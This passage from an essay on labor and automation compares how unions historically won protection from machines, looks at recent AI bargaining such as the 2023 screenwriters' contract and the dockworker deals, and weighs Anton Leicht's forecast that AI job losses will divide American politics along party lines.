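Railroad telegraphers did well by comparison. In 1962 an arbitrator ruled that the Chicago and North Western could lay them off as it chose, but had to give them 90 days' notice and pay them 60 percent of their annual earnings for up to five years (Time's *An End to Featherbedding*). Ben Heineman, the railroad's chairman, later led a commission that proposed an income floor.

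### Why some groups won protection

None of these unions stopped the machines, but the dockers, the firemen, the telegraphers and TWA's engineers got pay or a job tied to the particular change that threatened them. No law has given that to workers displaced by automation in general. All four groups could stop ships, trains or planes, and goods and passengers cannot wait long.

Farm workers displaced by mechanical cotton pickers in the same years had nothing like this. The 1935 labor law did not protect their right to organize, and unemployment insurance did not cover most of them until the 1970s. They could apply for retraining under the 1962 act, as could clerks, but few clerks outside government belonged to a union.

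The ability to stop work was not sufficient, though. Eastern's engineers grounded an airline and still lost, because pilots could learn the engineers' job within weeks and the two unions were quarreling. The coal miners' union was one of the strongest in the country, but customers could burn oil or gas instead, which weakened any threat to stop the mines. In 1950 the union accepted machinery in return for a payment on every ton into a fund for pensions and medical care. Hundreds of thousands of miners then lost their jobs, and the fund later withdrew medical coverage from those who had been out of work for more than a year.

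These agreements mostly protected people who already had jobs. When a fireman retired, the railroad could leave the post empty, and the young man it would have hired never knew he had lost a job. The agreements allowed these losses, which Snyder called "silent firings." An AI contract modeled on the firemen's award would likewise do nothing for a graduate who cannot find a first job.

### Bargaining over machines since 2023

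The 2023 screenwriters' strike lasted 148 days and produced the best-known contract terms on AI. Studios may not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work, which stops them from using it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. They may not require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI. The contract left open whether studios could train AI on old scripts. Actors struck the same year and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves.

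Like the dockers' agreement, the writers' contract protects people who are working but doesn't set how many people the studios must hire in total. In the 2023–24 season the number of television writing jobs fell by 42 percent, by the union's count. The contract could not have prevented these losses, which came mainly from the strike and the end of a boom in streaming series and had little to do with AI.

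Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association. About 47,000 of them struck for three days in October 2024 and went back to work with a promised raise of 62 percent over six years. The two sides left automation for later talks. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and lets ports add semi-automated cranes only if they also add jobs.

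West Coast dockworkers sold their restrictions in 1960, while East Coast dockworkers kept theirs and got a large raise. Air Freight News (2023) argues that West Coast ports benefited enormously from accepting machinery and that ports elsewhere missed out by resisting it. Some of that growth would have come anyway, because trade with Asia crosses the Pacific. But even the ILWU, the West Coast union, had second thoughts, and resistance to automation helped delay its contract in 2023.

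Elsewhere, unions have mostly turned to state governments, with mixed results. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO launched a campaign for state laws on AI at work. The same month Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed a union-backed bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and fire people. He had earlier vetoed bills from the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, to require a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. Transport unions and taxi drivers had more success in New York, where in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, dropped a plan to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City.

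### What programmers and clerks could do

In the mid-1950s, about one in three American workers belonged to a union. Now about one in ten does, and about 6 percent do in private companies. Membership is under 5 percent among programmers and similar workers, and between 1 and 2 percent in finance and insurance. Clerical workers are slightly more unionized, largely because many of them work for governments or the Postal Service.

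Strikes by office workers do less immediate damage, and that is a harder problem than low union membership, which organizing could solve. Software that is already running keeps running when its programmers walk out. About 600 technology workers at The New York Times struck in the week of the 2024 presidential election, the busiest time they could have picked, and the paper still published the election results. They went back after about a week and won a first contract a month later. A strike by insurance clerks would delay claims and annoy customers, but the president would be unlikely to intervene.

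AI also makes strikers easier to replace. Eastern had to find pilots and then spend weeks training them as engineers. A company whose programmers are on strike can give part of their work to AI agents the same day. The agents may do it worse, and someone has to check what they produce, so senior engineers who understand an old system probably keep considerable bargaining power for now, while junior staff have much less.

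Licensing also protects doctors, lawyers and accountants, because states can decide what a machine may do without a licensed professional. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy. Professional associations are good at lobbying for such rules. No state licenses programmers or data entry clerks, who are among the workers most exposed to AI.

Unions also disagree with each other about AI. Unions of electricians and other construction workers have generally supported data centers, which their members build, while the Teamsters want limits on self-driving trucks. In the 1950s, nearly every union could support retraining and faster growth.

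If unions can't organize the affected workers, the pressure will have to come through elections. Hall's argument that the New Deal came from outside pressure is consistent with this. Within a few years, Long and Townsend built movements largely among people whom no union represented. But both movements grew during a depression and promised money to millions of people at once.

### Leicht's case for a Democratic turn

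In the 1960s the Democratic Party was the unions' natural partner. Kennedy told the UAW convention in May 1962 that, after recent visits to business and medical groups, he had begun "to wonder how I got elected. And now I remember" (Kennedy 1962, *Address in Atlantic City at the Convention of the United Auto Workers*). But automation did not divide the parties, and both sponsored proposals for the 1964 commission.

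The policy writer Anton Leicht expects AI to be different. In his essay *AI & Jobs*, written soon after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, he gives four reasons why Democrats are more likely than Republicans to turn against AI over jobs.

Democrats who campaign against large corporations can add AI companies to their list without changing their message. Trump's closeness to technology executives makes it easy for Democrats to tie Republicans to these companies, and hard for Republicans to respond with their usual claim that they represent ordinary workers against city elites.

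Republicans would be running against something that happened while they governed. They would also split their coalition, which includes both technology investors who donate to the party and voters who distrust those investors.

Leicht also thinks the damage will fall more heavily on Democratic voters, because AI threatens office work more than manual work and junior staff more than senior staff. This suggests that young people in cities are the most exposed. Some Republican voters might even enjoy seeing Democratic voters lose out. But Leicht adds that people vote on anxiety about jobs more than on actual job losses, and the most exposed workers may not be the most anxious.

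Finally, Republicans can tell a better story, in which the country loses some office jobs but gains manual jobs building data centers and power plants. This story also supports their tariffs, which they defend as a way to create manual jobs.

Much of this held up in 2026. Democrats sponsored all the larger bills, from Wyden's unemployment benefits to Casar's tax. In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, a figure based largely on what knowledge workers earn. Democrats can quote the filing to argue that AI companies plan to profit from replacing people.

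The story about manual jobs has done less well, judging by November's local votes against data centers. The incumbency argument will also weaken, because Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 and will share the blame if nothing passes, and because Trump cannot run in 2028, so the next Republican nominee may have some room to change position.

### Republicans who don't fit

Josh Hawley, the Republican co-author of the bill on reporting AI layoffs, is the clearest exception. In a September 2025 speech he argued that only humans should drive cars and trucks, which goes further than the truck bills that Newsom vetoed.

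Other Republicans have taken positions similar to Hawley's. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Republican governors and senators had objected to it alongside Democrats. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, has warned for years about what AI will do to young workers. In December 2024 Trump sided with the East Coast dockers, writing that the savings from automation were "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm it causes for American Workers".

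Most of the people these Republicans defend do manual work. Dockers and truck drivers have strong unions, and many of these workers vote Republican. The Teamsters' president spoke at the Republican convention in 2024. Leicht's argument is mainly about office workers, and for them it still looks sound. Both parties could therefore oppose automation, with Republicans protecting drivers and dockers from robots and Democrats protecting clerks and graduates from software. That would leave office workers, who have weaker unions, dependent on the Democrats alone.

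The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is weaker evidence of agreement on jobs than it looks, because senators could support the states' right to regulate for other reasons, such as child safety and respect for local government. On jobs, Republicans have joined Democrats only on bills to collect data and study the issue, much as both parties backed the 1964 commission.

### Campaign money

Most political spending on AI in the 2026 elections came from the industry's side. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $125 million in 2025. It favors light national rules over state laws. Meta planned to spend about $65 million, mainly on state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a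 Republican, founded the group. These are early figures, and neither side's total is final.

Hashim judged in Transformer that the industry's groups did poorly despite their spending, while the pro-safety groups did well. Those results partly reflect which candidates each side had backed, because Democrats won so heavily that year.

The AI industry's network and its opponents' network each set up separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans. Groups that spend that much on elections usually know which party is on their side, but in 2026 neither the industry nor its opponents had decided. The two sides mainly disagreed about safety rules and state laws, and no group with comparable money campaigned mainly for workers who might lose their jobs to AI.

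### What would show a lasting split

One party-line vote on AI and jobs would be weak evidence that the parties will stay divided on the issue. In 1993 most House Republicans voted for NAFTA and most House Democrats voted against it, but in 2016 Republicans nominated Donald Trump, who called it a disaster. A division over AI and jobs would be lasting only if it continued after the president under whom it began left office.

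Recorded votes in the new Congress will give the first evidence. A vote on a measure that restricts or taxes the use of AI, such as Casar's, would be a better test than a vote on Wyden's benefits, because the parties have long disagreed about unemployment insurance. If at least nine in ten Democrats supported such a measure and at least nine in ten Republicans opposed it, and a second such vote after 2028 went the same way, the partisan split would look settled. If a quarter of Republicans joined Hawley in supporting it, Leicht's forecast would look doubtful.

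Voters also have to divide by party before AI becomes a party issue like taxes or guns. In July 2026, about half of adults agreed with neither party on AI. AI would have become a party issue if that share fell below a quarter and people's answers followed their party more closely than their occupation. If unionized truck drivers and unorganized clerks gave similar answers whichever party they belonged to, the division would be about work.

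The 2028 Republican primaries may settle the matter sooner. If a candidate who promised to restrict AI to protect jobs won early states against opponents backed by technology money, that would show that Republican voters do not accept the trade Leicht describes. Campaign donors would notice too, and any shift of the technology industry's money toward one party's candidates would probably come before most of the votes in Congress.
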